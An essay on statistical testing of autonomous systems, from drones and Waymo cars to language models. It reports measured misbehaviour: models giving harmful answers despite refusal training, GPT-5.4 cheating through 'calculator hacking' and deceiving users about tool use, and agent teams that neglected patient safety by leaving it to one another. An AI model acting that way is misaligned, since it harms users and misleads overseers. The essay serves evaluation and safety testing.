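Littlewood and Strigini's argument applies to extreme targets and does not rule out putting numbers on software reliability in general. Ashmore (2014), of the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such numbers are possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Where they are possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that do not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and the plant's designers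 add separate safety mechanisms so that they do not need a better one. Military systems often have looser safety targets than similar civil ones. The commander's target of one night in a thousand is expensive to test, but it is far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours.

### Independent trials, an unchanged system and realistic missions

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a team flies its thirty missions over three days, ten a day, and the unwanted behaviour depends on weather that changes only from day to day. The team effectively has three trials, and three trials without failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

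Independence also matters after fielding. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Suppose each drone in a force of a hundred fails on one night in a thousand. The same rate could mean that one drone fails every ten nights on average, which the others can cover for, or that all hundred fail together on one night in a thousand.

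The system must also stay the same throughout the tests. If engineers update the software after the twentieth mission, only the last ten clean missions are certain to apply to the current version, and ten clean missions cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The tester needs a separate argument for counting the first twenty.

Finally, the trials have to be a fair sample of the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation will occur in real use. Suppose the drones meet over a pad only on nights that follow a power cut, when every battery starts at the same charge, and then only on one such night in ten. If the tests take place at a base that loses power one night in a hundred, the failure rate there is one night in a thousand and the fleet just meets its target. At a remote base that loses power one night in five, the same fleet fails on one night in fifty.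 More testing at the first base would not reveal the rate at the second unless the testers recorded the power cuts and worked out the connection.

### When nobody knows the mix of situations

Sparrow, Tate and their colleagues, who also worked at IDA, argue that this last assumption usually fails for autonomous systems. They write that statistical sampling will not cope with the huge state space because testers probably will not know how often each situation arises, even when no enemy is trying to cause trouble. They also doubt that planned experiments, in which testers systematically vary several conditions, can guarantee adequate coverage, because the systems' responses are too complex and nonlinear.

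Autonomy makes the profile harder to determine. The maker of a pump can measure the pressures that pumps meet, but a drone's own choices help determine which situations it gets into, so new software can change its profile even if the base stays the same. The guards may also send it on harder patrols once they trust it. An enemy who learns of a weakness will create the situation that exposes it as often as possible.

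The objection is a strong one against any single overall rate for a new system. It leaves a tester with several things to do.

One option is to test each condition separately. Suppose the tester lists ten kinds of night and runs 59 trials of each, 590 in all, without a failure. If some mixture of these nights had a failure rate above 5 per cent, at least one kind of night would have a rate above 5 per cent, and that kind had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing its 59 trials. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds at 95 per cent confidence for any mixture of the ten, so the tester does not need to know which mixture will occur. This takes ten times as many trials. The limit also does not cover kinds of night that nobody listed, and the trials of each kind still have to be representative of it.

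Testers can also take the operational profile from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for the language models behind ChatGPT. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the bad replies in 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. After release, the team compared these forecasts with what the model did in real traffic.

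The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a form of cheating that the team calls "calculator hacking", and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that an old profile can serve fairly well for a new version, at least when the product and its users change slowly. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, but they were better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful.

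Before seeing the results, the team also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. Under the zero-failure formula, supporting a limit that low takes about 100,000 replies without a failure. A chatbot company can easily collect that many, but the developer of a new weapon has no earlier version in service from which to copy the profile, and even a good record of peacetime use would not include the enemy's reaction.

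Sparrow and colleagues recommend relying less on sampling. They want testers to search the state space for trouble spots, and to fit systems with instruments that show whether a bad action came from faulty perception, faulty reasoning or a poor choice among the options. An assurance argument would then combine the results with the other evidence. They note that armed forces already field equipment containing explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could confirm such figures by testing.

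### Waymo's 271 million miles and the closed freeway lanes

Cars have a better-known operational profile than weapons, and much longer records. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate from crashes was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

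Waymo's driverless cars had covered almost exactly this distance, 271 million miles, by June 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those two crash figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

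The match in mileage is a coincidence and does not mean that Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test. They required a run with no deaths, while Waymo's headline figure concerns injuries. They also assumed one unchanged system, and Waymo's engineers updated the software at least twice because of the honking alone. But in one respect the injury figures are better evidence than a run without deaths would be. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a run with no deaths would have been only slightly surprising. The difference between about 1,025 injury crashes and 185 is very unlikely to be luck, although it depends on Waymo's choice of comparison.

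An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The overall advantage therefore depends partly on where the cars drove.

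In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also attributes the ban to cars driving through construction zones. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

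The safety record and the ban are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ride in 50,000 meets a kind of freeway closure that the cars misread every time. The cars would fail on only 0.002 per cent of all rides, but at half a million rides a week that would mean ten incidents a week. A tester who sampled rides at random would need about 150,000 rides without a failure to rule out the problem.

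Even a sample that large would have missed the problem if the tester had counted only injuries, because the cars that entered the closure hurt nobody. The regulator used a different criterion for failure, which counts driving into a closed construction zone as a failure whether or not anyone is there.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody has come closer to an accident than one that stops at the cones, but a pass-or-fail score for injuries gives both a pass. If testers record how close each trial came to failure, they can sometimes estimate the rate of a kind of failure they have never seen.

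Suppose the commander's cameras record how close a second drone comes to an occupied pad each night. Over 1,000 nights, it comes within 12 metres on 100 nights, within 9 metres on 10, within 6 metres on one, and never within 3. The 1,000 nights without failure don't, on their own, rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, three times the claimed maximum. But the number of nights falls tenfold with each 3-metre reduction in distance. If that pattern continues, a second drone will come within 3 metres on about one night in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed maximum.

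The same method can also show that a run without failures is cause for concern. If the counts had been 16, 8 and 4, the pattern would suggest about two failures in a thousand nights, and the lack of failures so far would have been luck.

Much depends on the pattern continuing, and in the first example its last step rests on a single night. More fundamentally, Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers cannot assume continuity in software, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some stress gets too high. A bridge that bends a little under ten lorries will bend more under twenty, but a drone might behave well down to 4 metres and then switch to a different routine.

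Tests of driving software give this worry some support. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined eight openly available autopilots to see whether an autopilot that passes a critical test also passes less critical versions of it, as most test methods assume. Most did not satisfy this and a related assumption about consistency. Such an autopilot might avoid a car that pulls out at close range but hit one that pulls out further away, so distance would be a poor guide to how close the autopilot was to failing.

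With a simulator, the tester can produce the rarest close approaches instead of extrapolating to them. The tester simulates a few hundred nights and keeps the worst tenth, say those with an approach within 12 metres. New runs start from small variations on these, and the tester again keeps the worst tenth. After four rounds, the remaining runs represent an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This method, called subset simulation, takes hundreds of runs per round instead of tens of thousands in all.

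Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation to study extremely long or repetitive answers from language models. They graded each answer by its length or repetitiveness, and could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in use. Subset simulation reduces the number of tests needed to estimate the probability of rare events, but the tester still has to supply the operational profile.

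### Forecasting what a language model has not yet done

Language models are convenient for studying rare behaviour because a tester can repeat the same request thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When the team took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. A tester who tried each request once would have missed nearly all of these failures.

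A year earlier, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, had used such hidden probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in much larger deployments. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. A request with a *p* of one in a thousand will usually look safe in a test, but the tester can still measure *p*.

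Their method has three steps. They convert each request's *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line, with constants *A* and *B*, to the relationship between a score and the fraction of requests that exceed it:

ln(fraction of requests above ψ) = *A*ψ + *B*

To forecast the worst request among *n*, Jones and colleagues set the fraction to 1/*n*, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues give reasons for expecting the one that produces a straight line.

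Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous request in 100 has a *p* of 0.01 per cent and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a *p* of 0.1 per cent. The value of −ln *p* then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of the earlier value. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by three quarters again. A test of 1,000 requests therefore gives a forecast *p* of about 0.6 per cent for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and about 2 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000.

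Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72 per cent of the time. They also had some success forecasting whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

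A factor of ten either way is a wide margin of error, but the alternative is often a test set with no failures. The study by Jones and colleagues has more serious limits. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, although the model could have given the same help in many other words. The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many requests as the tests, while real services handle billions. The line was fitted to only ten scores, so a different test set can change it. The test requests also came from the same distribution as the later ones, so the study does not show what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt.

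Angell and colleagues removed the need for the stand-in sentences. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often therefore counts as one thousandth of an answer each time it occurs. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain repetition. From their estimates for 30 per cent of a large set of requests, they could predict the worst case in the other 70 per cent reasonably well.

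They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the risk. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance when given one paraphrase of that request. Littlewood and Strigini warned about this kind of jump. A forecast across thousands of varied requests can account for such jumps, because they are part of the pattern it fits. A tester who measures the risk of one request, or one drone mission, and assumes that similar ones carry a similar risk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand.

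Testers of physical systems could use the same weighting method by simulating many more power cuts and gales than usual and then scaling the failures down. To scale them correctly, they have to know how often power cuts and gales really happen, which they cannot read from a drone. Angell and colleagues could read the probabilities they needed from the language model, because it calculates the probability of every word it produces.

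## Choosing tests when most conditions will never be tried

Ten conditions with five settings each make 9,765,625 combinations, and a tester might have time to try fifty. Tate and colleagues consider comprehensive testing of adaptive systems impractical or impossible, so the choice of combinations is important. Drawing them at random from the operational profile is a good way to estimate a failure rate, but a slow way to find unwanted behaviour, because most of the combinations drawn will be ordinary. To find it faster, the tester can work out which conditions matter, cover combinations of them evenly, and then concentrate on those where trouble seems likely.

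### Which conditions to drop

The tester starts by listing every condition that might affect the system's behaviour, which engineers call factors. For the drones at the fence, these might include the wind, the number of working pads and how evenly the batteries are charged. A screening experiment then tries each factor at two settings to find those that make no visible difference.

Screening is cheap because the tester changes several factors at once. Four nights are enough for three factors:

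| Night | Wind | Batteries at the start | Pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Staggered | All working |
| 2 | Light | Equal | One broken |
| 3 | Strong | Staggered | One broken |
| 4 | Strong | Equal | All working |

In any two columns, each possible pair of settings appears exactly once. A table in which every pair appears equally often is called an orthogonal array (Kacker, Lagergren and Filliben, *Taguchi's Orthogonal Arrays Are Classical Designs of Experiments*, 1991). To estimate the effect of wind, the tester compares nights 3 and 4 with nights 1 and 2. The batteries and pads are balanced between these two pairs of nights, so their separate effects cancel out.

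The four nights can mislead the tester about the factors' combined effects. Suppose the drones meet over a pad whenever strong wind coincides with equal batteries, which happens only on night 4. The tester sees failures on half the windy nights and half the nights with equal batteries, but also on half the nights when every pad works and on none of the nights with a broken pad, so working pads seem to contribute to the problem. If the failure also required a broken pad, the tester would see no failures, because none of the four nights combines all three conditions, and might drop every factor as harmless.

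Testers also can't safely rely on common sense to choose which conditions to vary. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail the same test when the whole scene is rotated on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged. In a merge test, an autopilot called LMDrive pulled out ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when a second car was following at 45 metres. Most testers would not have thought to vary compass direction, and they might have left out the second car too.

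### Fifty tests for ten factors

If all ten factors survive screening, the tester can still cover every pair of settings in fifty trials. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists a 50-run array for ten factors with five settings each. The array has an eleventh column, which the tester can delete without upsetting the balance of the others.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs of settings, which makes 1,125 pairs of settings in all. Each trial includes 45 of these, so the fifty trials include 2,250, counting repeats, and the array spreads them so that each appears exactly twice. Fifty trials chosen at random would miss about 13 per cent of the pairs of settings.

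The array covers a much smaller share of larger combinations. Any four factors have 5⁴ = 625 combinations of settings, and fifty trials can include at most fifty of them. If a failure depends on one particular combination of four settings, and nobody knows which, the chance that the array includes it is at most 50/625, or 8 per cent. With fifty random trials, the chance is almost as high, at 7.7 per cent.

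Testers who worry about larger combinations can use a covering array, which Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) describe in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*. The tester chooses the largest size of combination to cover, and software produces a list of trials in which every combination up to that size appears at least once. The number of trials grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, but much faster with the size of the combinations. Covering every combination of four settings takes at least 625 trials.

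Even then, the tests cover only factors that somebody listed, and a fault may lie between two of the chosen settings. Testing a combination also may not reveal its fault. If the drones meet on only one in ten of the nights when two settings coincide, and the 50-run array includes two such nights, the chance of seeing them meet is 19 per cent.

### The rescue vessel with two cameras

In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, the Norwegian team of Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues applied these methods to a simulated rescue vessel made by the company Kongsberg. They looked for combinations of conditions in which the vessel unexpectedly failed its mission. The unmanned vessel receives a distress call giving another boat's position, searches for the boat, and succeeds if it detects it.

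The team listed twelve factors. Six described the surroundings: wind, waves, visibility, and the position, heading and speed of the boat in distress. The rest were mostly design choices, such as the camera's resolution and angle. A first screening of 16 simulated missions, with two settings per factor, showed an effect for six of the twelve. For example, the vessel found the boat on 75 per cent of missions when the boat was at the position given in the distress call, and on none when the boat was five kilometres from that position.

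A regression on the twelve factors accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in these results, which the team took as a sign that its estimates were trustworthy. This support is weaker than it seems, because with twelve factors and only sixteen results, a regression would account for 80 per cent on average even if the factors had no effect.

After consulting the company's experts, the team kept the six environmental conditions, gave each five settings, and ran a 25-run array with each of two cameras. The vessel failed to detect the boat once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution camera. Haugen and colleagues say that the usual "sunny day" approach, which starts from the most favourable settings and changes one factor at a time, would have found none of these failures.

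The team then tested suspicious areas more closely with arrays of eight runs. With the high-resolution camera, six of the eight runs around one point failed. Further runs showed that the vessel could find a boat four kilometres from its reported position in some conditions, but only two kilometres away in others. The team suggested making the required range depend on the conditions, or switching to the low-resolution camera in poor conditions.

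The low-resolution camera produced an odder result. One of its eight runs failed, in a wind of 14 metres per second with the boat 1.8 kilometres from its reported position. The team then ran more missions under conditions close to those of the failed run, halving the difference each time. The vessel found the boat on every run when the team shifted each factor by 0.16 per cent of its range, but missed it on every run when the shift was 0.08 per cent. For wind speed, those two shifts differ by less than 0.02 metres per second.

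Haugen and colleagues concluded that the vessel was robust with this camera and recommended no changes. That seems generous, because a region this thin is very easy to miss. If a few runs happened to hit one, there may well be many others.

The whole study took 259 simulated missions; the team calculated that trying every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. For one stage, the team also ran all 64 combinations and found 40 failures, compared with six in the eight-run array. The small array was enough to show that failures were common in that area, but it identified few of the combinations that failed. The full set also revealed effects from larger combinations of factors, which, when choosing its arrays, the team had expected to be insignificant.

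In the simulation, wind and waves always came from straight ahead, and the boat always lay at right angles to the vessel's course. There were no other ships and no second rescue vessel, so the study could not have found problems in how autonomous systems interact. Some parts of the simulator were simplified, although the company had calibrated it against real operations. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method when resources are limited and the system is not safety-critical.

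### Using each result to choose the next test

A tester who follows an array chooses all the trials in advance, but it is often more efficient to choose each trial after seeing the result of the last. Suppose two drones choose the same pad when their batteries run low 10 seconds apart, but not when they run low 60 seconds apart. The tester tries 35 seconds, the midpoint, and then keeps halving whichever interval contains the change in behaviour. Six trials locate the change to within a second, whereas trying every whole second in between would take 49.

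With several factors there may be many boundaries, with unknown shapes. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe a method for finding them from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It has four steps:

1. Run some scenarios in simulation and score the vehicle's performance in each.
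2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score for any untried scenario and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty grows with distance from the scenarios already run.
3. Choose a new scenario where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is large.
4. Run it, add the result to the data, and go back to the second step.

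The uncertainty in the third step keeps the tester from using every run on the first boundary found. A second program then groups the scenarios by outcome and identifies neighbouring scenarios that had different outcomes, which are good candidates for expensive live tests.

Mullins and colleagues applied this to a simulated undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal and then return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres across, stood in a two-kilometre area. The obstacles' east and north positions gave six factors, and the team scored whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it got back. They had given the vehicle simple decision rules so that there would be boundaries to find.

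Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. On a sharply divided function with two inputs, the search covered nearly all of the boundary with less than half as many runs as a standard method that spreads them evenly. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs needed. The search still did better than even spreading, but they acknowledge that it does not remove the exponential growth in the number of cases.

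Other methods search directly for failures. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most useful test cases from each round and combines and alters them to make the next. They tested a simulated military convoy in which a driverless vehicle followed a leader along a set path. The algorithm interfered with the follower's satellite positioning by blocking the signal, shifting the reported position by a fixed amount, or making it drift. It could vary when the interference started, how long it lasted and how large it was.

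Hickey and Vlahopoulos scored each run against one without interference, so that a barely completed mission counted as worse than a clean one. The algorithm also favoured variety, so that it would not keep returning the same failure. By the last round, a shift of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure. Over a minute, the drift alone adds six metres. They report that the search found many more failure conditions than random interference did, and that the failures caused by drift resembled behaviour seen in tests with position errors.

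### Why a fruitless search gives no failure rate

Suppose a search tries 1,000 simulated nights and the drones never meet over a pad. If those nights had been drawn at random from the operational profile, the result would rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent or more. The search did not draw them at random, so it supports no such limit. Strong wind may have blown on 900 of the nights, while the drones meet only in light wind after a power cut. Likewise, 600 failures in 1,000 searched nights would not mean a failure rate of 60 per cent, because all 600 might come from weather that occurs at the base once in ten years.

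The search may also have had little to guide it. If the tester scores trials only as pass or fail, and every trial passes, the fitted model is flat and has no steep places to explore. Finer scores help. Mullins and colleagues also scored how close the undersea vehicle came to each point and how much fuel it had left. But Li and colleagues point out that even with good scores, neither search algorithms nor machine-learning methods can guarantee finding the worst scenario.

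A tester can get a failure rate from deliberately difficult trials by weighting the failures, as Angell and colleagues did with language models. This is called importance sampling. The trials are still random, and each failure receives a weight:

weight = (probability of those conditions in real use) ÷ (probability that the tester selected them)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of trials.

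In the earlier example, a base loses power one night in a hundred, and the drones meet over a pad on one in ten of the nights that follow. The tester simulates 1,000 nights and gives each an even chance of following a power cut. About 500 do, and on about 50 of those the drones meet. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or one night in a thousand, which is correct. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 50,000 simulated nights to be as precise. The tester can also reuse the results for the remote base, which loses power one night in five. The weight there is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the same 50 failures give an estimate of one night in fifty.

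The tester has to know both the operational profile and how likely the sampling was to select each condition. Every condition that could lead to a failure must also have had some chance of being selected. A genetic algorithm does not normally provide these probabilities, because each round depends on the results of the last. But a tester can use one to find the conditions where failures seem most likely, and then draw a new random sample weighted towards them.

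Importance sampling helps much less with faults that nobody suspects, because concentrating on power cuts weakens the test for everything else. Only about 500 of the 1,000 simulated nights were ordinary nights. Even if none of those had produced a failure, they could rule out a failure rate of 0.6 per cent but not one of 0.3 per cent.

### Crashes that the tested car could not have avoided

Searches for dangerous driving scenarios have another problem. A tester can always produce a crash by making another vehicle swerve into the tested car, and this reveals nothing about the car's software. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the tested car is physically able to do, and so reject autopilots unfairly. They collected analyses of who was responsible for the crashes:

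| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

In another analysis, where reinforcement learning controlled the other vehicles, the share was between 6 and 37 per cent. Many crashes are also near-copies. The tool DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct.

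Tests can be too easy as well. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and will collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If one starts more than ten metres further away than the other, they will miss each other even if the tested car ignores the traffic. Li and colleagues therefore want scenarios in which the car must change its speed to pass and can do so safely.

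These figures are good evidence against using raw crash counts to judge or compare autopilots. The searches can still be useful to developers, since AV-Fuzzer found 41 crashes for which the other vehicles were not to blame.

Li and colleagues' own remedy is also narrow. They can calculate whether a safe response exists when the tested car meets one crossing or merging vehicle, but they say that doing this in general may be as hard as designing an autopilot. The remedy is therefore difficult to apply to jams among many vehicles, where emergent behaviour is most likely.

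They also limit their tests to conditions in which other drivers obey the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. This is reasonable for deciding whether an autopilot does what its developers promised. But Waymo's cars got into trouble at a construction closure on a freeway, and an enemy will not obey any rules. A tester could include such scenarios, check after each failure whether the system had a safe option, and report avoidable and unavoidable failures separately. Unavoidable crashes may still be a reason to keep the system away from certain places.

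### Testing the whole group

A tester cannot see drones competing for a pad or cars honking at one another by testing one machine, so the group has to be run together. Lanus and colleagues warn that the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each drone has three factors, such as charge, position and signal quality, with five settings each, one drone has 125 combinations and ten drones have 125¹⁰, or about 930 billion billion.

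An orthogonal array with 125 runs can cover every pair of settings among all thirty factors, but group effects often involve most of the group. The fence went unwatched when all ten drones began the evening fully charged. If the tester assigns the settings to the array at random, the chance that at least one of the 125 runs starts all ten drones fully charged is at most about one in 78,000.

Choosing better factors helps more than using a larger array. Lanus and colleagues distinguish local factors, which belong to one machine, from global factors, which describe the machines' combined interactions and their surroundings. In their example of a satellite network, local factors include each satellite's sensors and software, and global factors include the number of satellites, their positions and the links between them. For the drones, the tester could replace ten separate battery charges with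 one global factor, the spread between the fullest battery and the emptiest. Five evenings would then cover all its settings, including the one in which every drone starts with the same charge. To choose this factor, the tester still has to suspect that the spread might matter.

On a battlefield, the tester must also decide which systems to test together. Porter and colleagues suggest drawing a network in which each link between two systems is labelled with how likely they are to interact, how much the mission depends on that interaction, and how badly they cope with surprises. A link that passes through an adaptable human might get low priority, while a long chain of inflexible machines might get high priority even if the machines at its ends never interact directly. Experts would have to guess the labels at first and correct them as data came in. The tester would then try many cases in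 rough simulations, study the interesting ones in more detailed simulations, and save live tests for the most important.

Porter and colleagues favour a central organisation for most of this testing, with individual programmes adding detailed trials of their own. If each programme tests its own system against all the others, two programmes will pay to test the same interaction. And if an Air Force system sets off strange behaviour in an Army system, Porter and colleagues expect each service to want the other to fix it.

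### AI agents that left safety to one another

Testers can run the same test many times on a single software agent and on a group of agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI models with teams of them on 12 tasks. It found that the teams behaved less ethically than the single models, even though developers had trained each model to follow ethical rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

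In one task set by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this exercise if missed. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They repeated most versions about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

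With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about five for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted either result from a single agent's behaviour, or the second result from the first.

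Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank by 84 per cent, to four points.

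That calculation does not prove the cause, because the runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. Another AI model also labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Changing who was responsible is a more direct test. When the manager made one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change anyone's work, teams improved markedly with three of the five models. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. With it, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task, but a gap of eight points remained for one model on the news task. Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions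 to look for safety problems.

The study covers only Claude models, and the goals in both programming tasks conflicted by design, so the gaps may differ in ordinary work. But these teams behaved differently with a safety lead than without one, even though they used the same model. The factors listed for a trial of such a team should therefore include how it divides responsibility, along with the number of agents and the model they run on.

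## The argument for counting the whole test history

By the time an operational test starts, the developers have usually run many more trials than the operational testers will. Most of those trials involved earlier versions of the system, and some ended in failure. Tate and colleagues argued in 2016 that evaluators should count these trials too, including the failures, rather than judge the finished system only on its own results.

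### What the 2016 papers claim

Tate and colleagues concluded that the usual developmental and operational tests would not generally be enough to show that an autonomous system is safe and effective. One reason is the size of the state space. Another is that an autonomous system, unlike an ordinary machine, has to decide on its own commands as well as carry them out faithfully, in surroundings whose uncertainties testers cannot model well. If the system learns, its behaviour may also change after the last test, so they suggest that in practice the test phase may never end.

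*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses statistics to reach a similar view, with driverless cars as its example. It recommends combining operational results with evidence from design and verification.

Tate and colleagues want developers to keep performance data from the start of development and compare it throughout with a stated standard. An evaluator could then draw on formal proofs about the design, test results, comparisons of actual with predicted behaviour, earlier certification of related claims, and the system's record in similar use. The developer's track record might also count.

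The companion volume's appendix on oracles describes four kinds of evidence that go beyond a simple pass:

- **Design:** engineers have proved mathematically that the system has certain properties.
- **Historical consistency:** the system has met its requirements steadily, or increasingly well, over time.
- **Corrective action:** fixes have removed the problems that engineers diagnosed.
- **Robustness:** the system has behaved acceptably outside the conditions of its past trials.

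Tate and colleagues write that "a long arc of increasing dependability", from early trials through use in the field, "justifies more confidence than simply passing a suite of qualification tests" once development is over. They find the trend especially persuasive when it appears both in the behaviour of the whole system and in low-level requirements.

This claim is easy to overstate. Tate and colleagues do not say that a good test history makes final tests unnecessary or shows that a system is free of unwanted behaviour. They give no data on whether systems with such histories did better in service, and they acknowledge that much work remains on how to organise evidence from development into an argument.

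### The argument as a series of steps

Tate and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as premises and a conclusion, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

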